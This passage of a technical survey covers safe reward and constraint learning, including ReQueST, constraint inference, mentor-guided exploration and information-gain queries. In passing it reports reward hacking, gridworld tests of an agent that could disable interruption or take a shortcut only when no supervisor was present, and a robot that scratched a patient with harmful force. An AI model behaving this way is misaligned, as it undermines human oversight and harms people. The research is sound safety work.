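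Listing states one by one is impractical when each state is a camera image. Alice can label behaviour instead, but usually the robot has to do something before she can label it, so it would have to drive into a ditch to learn that ditches are bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, which avoids this by having the person label behaviour that the robot has generated but not carried out.

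The robot first explores without the person, for example by acting at random, and trains a model of how the environment works. It uses this model to generate trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This process continues until the person is satisfied with what the networks have learned. The robot starts planning with the learned reward only after that.

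Each round includes four kinds of imagined trajectory:

| The robot imagines behaviour that… | Purpose |
|---|---|
| the networks disagree about most | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions |
| has the highest predicted reward | Catch reward hacking before deployment |
| has the lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states |
| differs most from what the person has labelled | Cover places where the uncertainty estimates are still poor |

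If J(τ) is the score of trajectory τ on one of these measures, and p(τ) is its probability under the robot's model, the robot looks for the trajectory with the highest

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a small one allows strange but informative ones.

In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never fell into the trap. Two comparison methods, which were limited to questions about real trajectories from the training environment, didn't learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy,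 2019) shows the ReQueST agent reaching the goal in only roughly 60 to 80% of runs.

This test was very favourable to ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of movement by hand, so the agent didn't have to learn it. They also set λ to 0, so imagined paths could jump from the agent's starting point to anywhere on the map, including the trap. A program that labelled every position correctly stood in for the person. When the agent started from the same point in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse.

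An image-based racing game was a harder test because the agent had to learn its own model of the game. ReQueST scored up to about 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Realistic trajectories worked best here, and those with the lowest predicted reward mattered most because the car rarely left the road otherwise.

The agent's caution depends on values that the researchers chose. In the navigation task, a good step was worth 1 and an unsafe step −10. In the racing game, they were worth 10 and −1. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore has an expected value of −0.1 in the navigation task and 8.9 in the racing game. The label "unsafe" identifies which states are bad but not how bad they are.

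ReQueST also moves part of the safety problem to an earlier stage, because the robot can enter unsafe states while it explores at random to learn how the environment works. Reddy and colleagues argue that one model of the environment can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random exploration. But if lava appears in none of that data, the robot is unlikely to imagine it clearly enough for Alice to label it.

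### Learning constraints from detours

Alice also reveals forbidden states by going around them. Suppose each step lowers her reward by 1, and she takes a five-step detour instead of walking three steps through a red cell. With β = 1, she would do this only 12% of the time if the cell were allowed, and every time if it were forbidden. A robot that started at 50–50 would be 89% sure that the cell is forbidden after seeing one detour, and about 99% sure after a second. If the route through the cell were no shorter, the robot would learn much less.

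*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of reasoning to find one set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) compute a posterior over constraints, so the robot can tell how certain each constraint is and ask about the doubtful ones or plan cautiously around them. Their method works with imperfect demonstrations, random environments, and separate state-action pairs that don't form a full trajectory. They report that it infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. For large environments, they infer constraints in smaller regions and then combine the results.

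This method's weakness is that the robot must know the ordinary reward, which here is the penalty for each step. If Alice walked around the red cell because she likes the view, the robot will wrongly conclude that the cell is forbidden.

Many of these methods are also slow because they have to plan again for every set of constraints they consider. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid this by having the person sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. They write the reward as

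r(s) = (w + c ∘ p)·φ(s)

where w holds the known weights, p the unknown penalties, and c a 1 or 0 for each feature, depending on whether it is a constraint. (The symbol ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry.) Their sampler picks a feature at random and either switches its c or changes its penalty slightly. It keeps the change if this explains the person's groups better, and sometimes even if it doesn't. None of this requires planning.

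The person also says how much better one group of trajectories is than another, because an ordinary comparison shows only which trajectory is better. This lets the robot distinguish a region with a penalty of −10 from one with a penalty of −100. However, someone has to supply trajectories that enter the very bad region, which is fine in a simulator but not when a real robot would have to enter a flower bed.

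*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines whether an ordinary reward inference method could learn constraints as penalties in the reward. Another problem with treating constraints this way is that a penalty large enough in one environment may be too small in another. A penalty of −10 keeps the robot out of the red cell when the detour takes 2 extra steps, but if the robot later works somewhere with a detour of 20 extra steps, it will go straight through the cell.

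### What safe behaviour leaves out

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the constraints learned from safe demonstrations cover all the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failures themselves. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if its brakes are half as strong. At that speed, a safe driver in the first car always starts braking at least 10 metres from a wall. A robot that learns this limit and applies it to the second car will hit the wall. In a car with better brakes, it would stop unnecessarily early. So a constraint learned from one vehicle or robot may be wrong for another, even when the person wants the same thing.

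Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, combine safe demonstrations with a language model's general knowledge. They filmed a person moving objects around other objects on a table, such as a cup around a stove, and measured how far apart the person kept them. ChatGPT rated how safe about 60,000 pairs of household objects are together. The score for a pair of objects at distance d is

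share of safe distances below d × prior probability that the pair is safe

Suppose 10% of the distances between a cup and a laptop in the videos are below 30 centimetres, and the prior for this pair is 0.5. The score at 30 centimetres is then 0.05. This is below the required minimum of 0.1, so the robot keeps the cup further away. The full method also weakens the prior's effect as the distance grows. The score is not quite a probability of safety, because calculating a true posterior would also require examples of unsafe behaviour, which Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't collect.

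In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky its movements looked. Movements planned with the method's scores got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a person operating the arm and 14 and 13 for two policies trained on demonstrations. In a separate test, 17 people ranked videos of movements in two scenes. The method's choices of the safest and riskiest movements matched theirs in both scenes, while those of ChatGPT 5 in its thinking mode matched in 9 of 12 attempts. But this test covered only four choices, and ChatGPT was given only the first and last frames of each video, while the method used twenty.

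The videos covered only seven pairs of objects, so for most other pairs the robot depends heavily on ChatGPT's ratings, which may not match what Alice thinks is dangerous.

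## Setting the pace of exploration while the goal is uncertain

However much Alice tells her robot, it will eventually face a place or a choice that nothing so far has covered. A natural rule is to explore no faster than she does, but this can mean two things. The rule could limit where the robot goes, so that it enters new situations no sooner than Alice would, or than she would approve. It could also limit what the robot believes, so that it becomes no more certain of her goal than she is. A robot can satisfy one version and break the other. For example, it might ask permission before every step and still conclude from Alice's first week with a film service that she loves documentaries, when she was only trying them out.

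### Why an agent shouldn't try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without this assumption. They considered agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer program could describe, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is by then. This is a lenient standard, and an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy would get it out. Even so, such an agent will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated:

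1. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous a few times and will never try it again.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximum reward forever after one more try.
3. In that environment the agent would fall short forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything, without end.
4. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is 0.7% after 500 tries.

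The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever. The agent can also survive if the dangerous option disappears for good. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself has lost most of its other abilities too.

The conclusion applies only to agents that rule nothing out. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it. An agent that weighs probabilities can also decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. Once the risky action has failed at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it will never give the reward. Another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.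 It is then safe, but it will miss the larger reward if there is one. A person who already knows what is dangerous can give the agent a better option.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of deferring falls to 0, and Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

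Mentee was tested in a 10 by 10 gridworld with reward dispensers and with traps that take away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, and over 20 runs it did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three had no mentor, so the result mostly shows the value of knowing where the traps are. Mentee is safe only while it defers, because when it acts alone it maximises expected reward and could misjudge a new situation and walk into a trap.

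Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent cautious when it acts alone. The agent has a posterior over world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what reward it will get. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and plans for the worst of them. Here is an invented example, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

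| World-model | Posterior | Value of a shortcut over red floor | Value of the familiar route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red floor is ordinary | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The red floor is slippery | 27% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The red floor is lava | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

A 95% pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.6 under both. A 99% pessimistic agent also considers the lava model, so it takes the familiar route.

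To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It calculates the value that mentor would get in that world, and defers if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the 99% pessimistic agent draws the world-model with the ordinary floor and a mentor who would take the shortcut. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.4 / 2, or 20%. The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

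As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee. Let E be any event that hasn't happened yet, such as the robot entering lava. Then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − pessimism) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of a world-model that matches reality until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model predicts exactly as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it relative to the truth. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0.

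This addresses a weakness of the cautious planners described earlier, which drive onto unseen terrain if no candidate on their list penalises it. Here the list includes a suitable penalty for every event below some level of computational complexity, without the designer having to name the events. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a pessimism of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, because this raises the probability of both the true model and its pessimistic twin.

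The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If Alice once drives through lava by mistake, the agent then goes by the rewards it observes, which may include no lava penalty. The agent is also just as reluctant to cause good events for the first time, such as picking up a pot of gold. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's candidates. They don't establish when the agent will perform well, and the full calculation is feasible only with very simple world-models.

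Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show when an agent can mostly stop asking a mentor for help. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary, risk-free setting, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor approach 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as acting alone in states close to ones the agent has asked about, and asking everywhere else.

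### Asking less as places become familiar

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, use a simple version of this idea, loosely modelled on how people raise children. Before each step, their agent looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how many times it has asked for help in surroundings like these. If the count is f, it asks again with probability

p^f

where p is a number that the designer chooses. When the agent asks, it proposes two actions. The person picks one, or answers "either" or "neither", and the agent learns to choose actions the way the person does.

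| Earlier questions in these surroundings | Chance of asking, p = 0.5 | Chance of asking, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 69 | practically 0 | 50% |

The count rises only when the agent asks a question, so passing through a place without asking doesn't make it more familiar. Over 100 visits to the same surroundings, the agent will ask six or seven times with p = 0.5 and about 70 times with p = 0.99.

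Frye and Feige tested the rule in a gridworld with land, a goal, and water that kills the agent. They trained each kind of agent from scratch 1,000 times and counted how often it died before it learned the best policy. One version recorded its behaviour and had the person compare actions afterwards, instead of asking in advance.

| Agent | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
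|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
| Comparisons afterwards only | 47 | – | 51 |
| PARENTING, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| PARENTING, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent needed about as many answers as the one that only collected comparisons afterwards, but it died about 80 times less often. So most of the gain in safety came from the timing of the person's answers rather than their number.

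The agent also did well in gridworlds designed around other safety problems. In one, it could press a button to stop people from interrupting it, and after 50 questions its preferred policy never pressed it in 100 trials. In another, a shortcut carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present. Agents trained with the supervisor present never took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, though 4 out of 100 ran into a wall instead.

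An agent that only copies approved actions might never do better than the person. To address this, Frye and Feige show the person increasingly long clips, so that they can see when a surprising first move leads to a good result. In a garden-watering task, the simulated person's policy watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four steps, the agent scored close to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five.

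In all of these tests, a program with perfect knowledge of the dangers stood in for the person. Frye and Feige present PARENTING as a method for settings where people already understand what is dangerous. The method also depends on what counts as familiar. If the danger is out of sight, four ordinary neighbouring cells will look like many others, and the agent will probably walk on without asking.

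People can also guide where a robot explores without changing the goal it pursues. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, show a person two states that a robot has visited and ask which is closer to a given target. The robot returns to promising states and explores at random from there. It learns how to reach states from its own recorded experience, not from the person's answers, so wrong answers slow it down but don't bias what it learns. However, someone still has to specify the target correctly, and starting from a promising state doesn't make random exploration safer.

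### When early choices look like preferences

So far, the person has known more than the agent. But Alice may not know what she likes until she has tried it. In an invented example, she joins a film service that offers thrillers, comedies and documentaries. She tries all three for ten evenings and finds she likes thrillers best. She then picks a thriller 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With β = 1, these rates imply that she values thrillers 2.1 more than comedies. The table shows what a system would infer if it assumed she had known her preferences all along and applied the Boltzmann rule to all her choices so far.

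| Evenings | Thrillers | Comedies | Documentaries | Inferred value of thrillers minus comedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 74 | 13 | 13 | 1.7 |

After ten evenings the system wrongly estimates that she prefers comedies to thrillers, and after 100 it still underestimates how much she likes thrillers. If it acts on its first estimate and offers mostly comedies, she may never discover that she prefers thrillers.

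*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. In each round of their version, the person requests an option, the robot decides which option they get, and only the person sees the reward. If the person already knows their tastes and only sometimes requests the wrong option, the robot can help simply by always supplying the most requested one. Its total expected loss then stays finite however many rounds there are.

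The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose Alice knows that comedies are decent, but the first thriller she sees is bad. She asks for a comedy, the robot supplies what she has asked for most, and neither of them gets any more evidence about thrillers. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this forever. The robot can avoid this by supplying every option now and then, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise supplying the most requested one. This works as long as the person requests whatever has gone best so far more often than any other option.

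They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each paying 1 or 0. The table compares a robot that knew how the person was learning with one that assumed the person already knew their tastes. "Fit" is the log density of the true rewards after five choices, where the prior scores 0. "Gain" is the change in total reward from having the robot's help.

| How the person chooses | Fit, learning modelled | Fit, tastes assumed known | Gain, learning modelled | Gain, tastes assumed known |
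|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be good | 0.03 | −0.30 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person's tastes were settled, its estimate was worse than the prior for three of the five learners, so in those cases it would have done better to ignore what it saw. Under the same assumption, its help reduced the total reward of every learner but one. Help can also reduce the reward when the robot knows that the person is learning but expects the wrong kind of learner. When it expected the third kind but met the first, its help reduced the total reward by 2.18.

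The person who switches after every loss does poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because the robot can infer from each request whether the last option gave a reward. With help, this person lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner.

In another version, the robot goes first and either picks an option or lets the person pick. In the best policies that Chan and colleagues found, the robot first tried all the options evenly so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally supplied that option itself. The robot therefore explored faster than the person would have, but became confident only after the person had learned about the options. This is fine for films, where the worst outcome is a boring film, but if one of the options were lava, the robot would need someone's approval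 before trying it.

### What a learner's choices can reveal

Exploration can also be informative, because when someone gives up on an option is a clue to how bad it was. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that an observer can recover the actual rewards from watching a single learner, if the observer knows which of certain standard learning algorithms the learner uses. When the learner is expected to try an option n times, the average error in estimating its reward can't in general be below 1/(16√n), so someone who quickly finds the best option reveals little about the others. Some learners reveal nothing about how much worse the other options are. If Alice picks films at random for a month and then commits to her favourite genre, her choices show only which genre she likes best.

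Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead estimate the learner's current beliefs, which may be wrong. This fits the idea that the robot should be no more certain of its estimate than the person is of theirs. In one of their models, the probability of choosing an option depends on the learner's estimate of its value divided by the learner's uncertainty. Suppose Alice picks thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%. If her uncertainty about each is 0.5, she believes thrillers are 0.84 better. If it is 0.1, she believes they are only 0.17 better, because a smaller difference leads to the same choices when she is more certain of her estimates.

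The method works only while she is still exploring. With an uncertainty of 0.5, misjudging her 80% chance of choosing an option as 80.09% changes the inferred difference by 0.003, but misjudging a 99.9% chance as 99.99% changes it by 0.63. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which she still has a reasonable chance of choosing either option. They also assume that the observer can estimate these chances and knows how uncertain the learner was at the start.

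Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing the person's algorithm. They consider two kinds of learner:

- **A no-regret learner** may choose in any way at all, as long as the average reward lost per round, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to 0.
- **A Boltzmann learner** follows the Boltzmann rule using estimated rewards, and these estimates approach the true ones over time.

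The observer updates its own estimate after every choice, and its average error is guaranteed to shrink to 0. The results are the same for repeated choices among fixed options and for movement through different states.

| What the observer wants to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action, measured by the reward lost from acting on the estimate | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
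| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person would choose | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee for a no-regret learner comes from a very simple method. The observer gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person did last and 0 to everything else. Its recommendations are then the person's own choices, one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person has lost at most f(T) after T rounds, the observer loses at most

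1 + f(T)

where the extra 1 covers the first round, when it has nothing to copy. If trying out genres costs Alice 6 points over 100 evenings, a system that recommends whatever she watched the night before loses at most 7.

The full reward is out of reach because different rewards can lead to the same choices. Suppose Alice watches only thrillers from the first evening. She might love thrillers and dislike the other two genres, or she might like all three equally. She loses nothing in either case, and any estimate of her reward will be far off in at least one of them. This matters if the service runs out of thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that knowing the best action may not be very useful in practice, and that one may want a reward that still works in a different environment.

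A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she still occasionally chooses worse options, and she chooses the worst ones least. The observer can then use the same counting method as in the film table, and the early exploration gradually stops affecting the estimates. For choices among fixed options, this result also settles part of what the table lists as conjectured. If no estimated reward is off by more than e, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best, so the loss from acting on the estimates shrinks as they improve. The conjectured bounds are tighter and, unlike the existing result, do not weaken when the person rarely picks some option.

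### What going slowly costs

In PARENTING, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 took 18 more answers in total and prevented about 14 deaths. That is well worth it for a real robot but pointless in a simulator, where deaths do no harm. More varied surroundings also require more answers. If each answer takes Alice half a minute, 70 questions take her 35 minutes and cover only one arrangement of neighbouring cells. ReQueST has people label imagined behaviour, so they do this work before deployment, but they still have to do it.

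The agent can also miss out on rewards. The mentor's random wandering led Mentee away from the reward dispensers, and Mentee was slow to return. A system that copies Alice's last choice can't introduce her to thrillers before she finds them herself.

The methods also need different things from the person:

| Method | What the person has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Mentee and the pessimistic agent | Avoid catastrophes when choosing actions, but not perform well or explain what is dangerous |
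| PARENTING | Recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it, and a better result when shown one |
| Assistive bandit | Usually request whatever has gone best so far, without knowing their tastes in advance |
| Copying the last choice | Lose little reward overall while learning |
| Counting a Boltzmann learner's choices | Eventually learn the true rewards, and keep making mistakes in proportion to how little they cost |

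Alice may be competent in one of these ways but not another. She can know that lava is deadly long before she knows whether she likes thrillers. Her robot should therefore act on her first "no" near lava, but treat her first ten film choices as weak evidence of her taste.

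## Asking questions that narrow the posterior

A robot that waits for Alice to object, or to settle on a favourite kind of film, learns only about what happens to come up. It can learn faster by asking her questions, but answering takes her time, so it has to choose them well. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot asked yes-or-no questions about forbidden states when no policy fitted its lists. A more general method scores every possible question by how much the robot expects to learn from the answer.

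### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In the example with four possible goals, the robot gave a, b and c about 30% each and d about 9% after Alice wrote proxy a. That posterior has an entropy of 1.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer will lower this number. It also equals

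H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

where w is the goal Alice might have. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what she will answer. The second is how unsure she would be herself, averaged over her possible goals. As Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Asking Easy Questions*, the best questions are ones where the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

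Suppose β = 1 and the robot asks Alice to choose between a clear route and a route over one cell of the unseen terrain.

1. Under a and d she doesn't care about the terrain, so she picks each route half the time. Under b she almost always picks the clear route, and under c she almost never does.
2. Averaged over the posterior, she picks the clear route 50% of the time, so the first term is 1 bit.
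3. Her own uncertainty is 1 bit under a and d, which have a combined probability of 39%, and almost 0 under b and c. The second term is therefore 0.39 bits.
4. The expected information gain is 1 − 0.39, or 0.61 bits.

| Alice chooses between | Robot's uncertainty | Alice's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clear routes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A clear route and one grass cell | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
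| A clear route and one unseen cell | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Three grass cells and one unseen cell | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The most informative question leaves out the clear route. Under goal a, Alice would be equally likely to choose a clear route or the unseen terrain, but she has a definite preference between the unseen terrain and three cells of grass.

The first row shows why the second term matters. A robot that looked only for answers it couldn't predict could ask Alice to compare two identical routes. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular earlier method, has this flaw, since a set of identical options is among the best questions by its measure. The method can also produce questions with nearly identical options, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In their user studies, 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real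 robot each answered 15 questions from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour.

Bıyık and colleagues also propose that the robot stop asking when no question has an information gain above its cost. They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof treats all later questions as fixed in advance. If the robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer, a pair of questions may be worth asking even though neither is worth its cost alone.

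The second term is also only as good as the robot's model of what Alice can judge. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward and revises it based on how the trained robot performs. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for a robot arm handling objects, but only 0.36 for robots caring for patients. One high-scoring robot scratched a patient's itch with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. If a robot asks Alice to compare two videos that differ mainly in contact force, its formula may count the question as easy even if she can't see the difference.

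For years, researchers used information gain mostly with linear rewards and other small models, because calculating it requires samples from the posterior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain to neural networks. The method keeps a Gaussian posterior over a few directions in which the network's weights can vary, and updates it after every answer. It matched or beat four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, both in calibration and in the number of questions needed, and ran much faster.

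A robot can also waste questions on things it doesn't need to know. If a free detour avoids the lava, it makes no difference whether lava is worth −10 or −100 to Alice. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much a question would tell the robot about whether its planned action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. One version gives more weight to states the robot would visit often. In a 10 by 10 gridworld with two possible starting cells, this version reached zero regret within 50 questions, ahead of methods that tried to learn the whole reward. When the robot could start anywhere in an 8 by 8 grid, learning about actions and learning the whole reward led to similar results, since nearly every state mattered. The paper also proves a limit on how many questions the unweighted version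 needs, but the limit is very loose, at more than a trillion for 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

### Comparing flawed reward functions

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) apply information gain to the 2017 method. The robot repeatedly offers Alice a few reward functions instead of having her write a single reward. She picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and the robot updates its posterior with the usual likelihood.

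Their example is a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). The details of the flights below are made up to fit their description.

| Flight | Value to Alice | Value if she didn't mind red-eyes |
|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, red-eye | −14 | −11 |
| $7, nonstop, red-eye | −10 | −7 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |

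Alice first penalises only the price, and the program picks the $6 flight. She then adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The program picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she forgot about red-eyes, so the program later books a cheap one when she would have paid more to fly by day.

Ordinary inverse reward design hardly helps the robot learn whether she minds red-eyes, because the $7 flight is best either way. Suppose the robot starts at 50–50, β is 1, and she can write three rewards, one leading to each flight. She would write the reward for the $7 flight 94% of the time if she minds red-eyes and 98% of the time if she doesn't. After seeing that reward, the robot lowers its probability that she minds from 50% to 49%.

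Now the robot offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stops. One penalises only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for a red-eye and leads to the $8 flight. Both are bad rewards, but Alice would choose the second 73% of the time if she minds red-eyes and only 12% of the time if she doesn't. If the robot had started with this question and she had chosen the second, it would have been 86% sure that she minds them. Her choice reveals her opinion of red-eyes here because the good flight, which had hidden it, is no longer an option.

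A perfectly reliable person who picks the best of four rewards can give only four different answers. Having them compare the rewards in pairs can reveal which of the 24 possible rankings they hold.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question. In a discrete query, Alice picks from a short list of rewards. The normalising constant is easy to compute because the sum covers only that list. The robot draws a pool of 100 rewards in advance and plans under each, so it doesn't have to plan while she waits. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from the pool, so the robot builds the list greedily, starting with one at random and repeatedly adding whichever reward raises the information gain most. This takes at most about 500 evaluations, and it worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random lists.

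In a feature query, Alice sets one or a few weights herself, perhaps with sliders, while the robot fixes the others. She can watch the behaviour change as she moves a slider, which may be easier than judging two rewards that differ in many ways. The robot chooses which weights to leave free and tunes the fixed ones to make her answer informative, as it did above when it set the weight on stops to 0. Feature queries took more computation, up to a few seconds per question.

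The tests used a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and a 10 by 10 gridworld with 20 hot or cold objects. The robot considered a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions about one training environment. It then planned in 100 new environments for the average reward under its posterior. Simulated people answered by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β the robot assumed.

To compare directly with the 2017 method, which requires considering every possible proxy, the researchers cut the number of candidates to 10,000. They also repeated that method's single large question 20 times. Longer lists were better for the first question, but short lists overtook the original method after about five questions, even when the robot chose the lists at random. By then the robot mostly knew which behaviour was best in training, but still had to learn how the worse options compared. Choosing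 questions by information gain did better still, and its advantage over random questions grew as the uncertainty shrank.

In another test, the true reward also depended on products of features, which gave it hundreds of terms. The robot could still learn it from questions about simple linear rewards, because the inference uses only the behaviour that a reward produces. But when the robot assumed that the true reward was also linear, its uncertainty fell and it did badly in the new environments. Information gain couldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures uncertainty only among the rewards the robot considers possible.

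These results come from simulated people, so they are weak evidence of how well real people would answer. For example, longer lists reduced the total regret over the 20 questions, but the simulated people chose as well from a long list as from a short one. The method still can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava if the training environment has none.

### Proposing new environments

The robot can get around this limit by also choosing the environment. In the four-goal example, asking Alice to write another reward for the same lawn has an expected information gain of 0.17 bits. Asking her to write one for a map with a clear route and a route over the unseen terrain has a gain of 0.65 bits, so the robot would show her that map.

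He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, build this into the usual trial and error of reward design. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward for the environments seen so far.
2. The robot treats it as evidence and updates its posterior.
3. The robot samples 64 environments from a large collection and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's next reward in each.
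4. It shows the designer the most informative one. The designer either revises the reward to work in all the environments or writes a separate one for the new environment.

If the designer notices in the new environment that a feature is missing, they can add it. The robot then recomputes its posterior from all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

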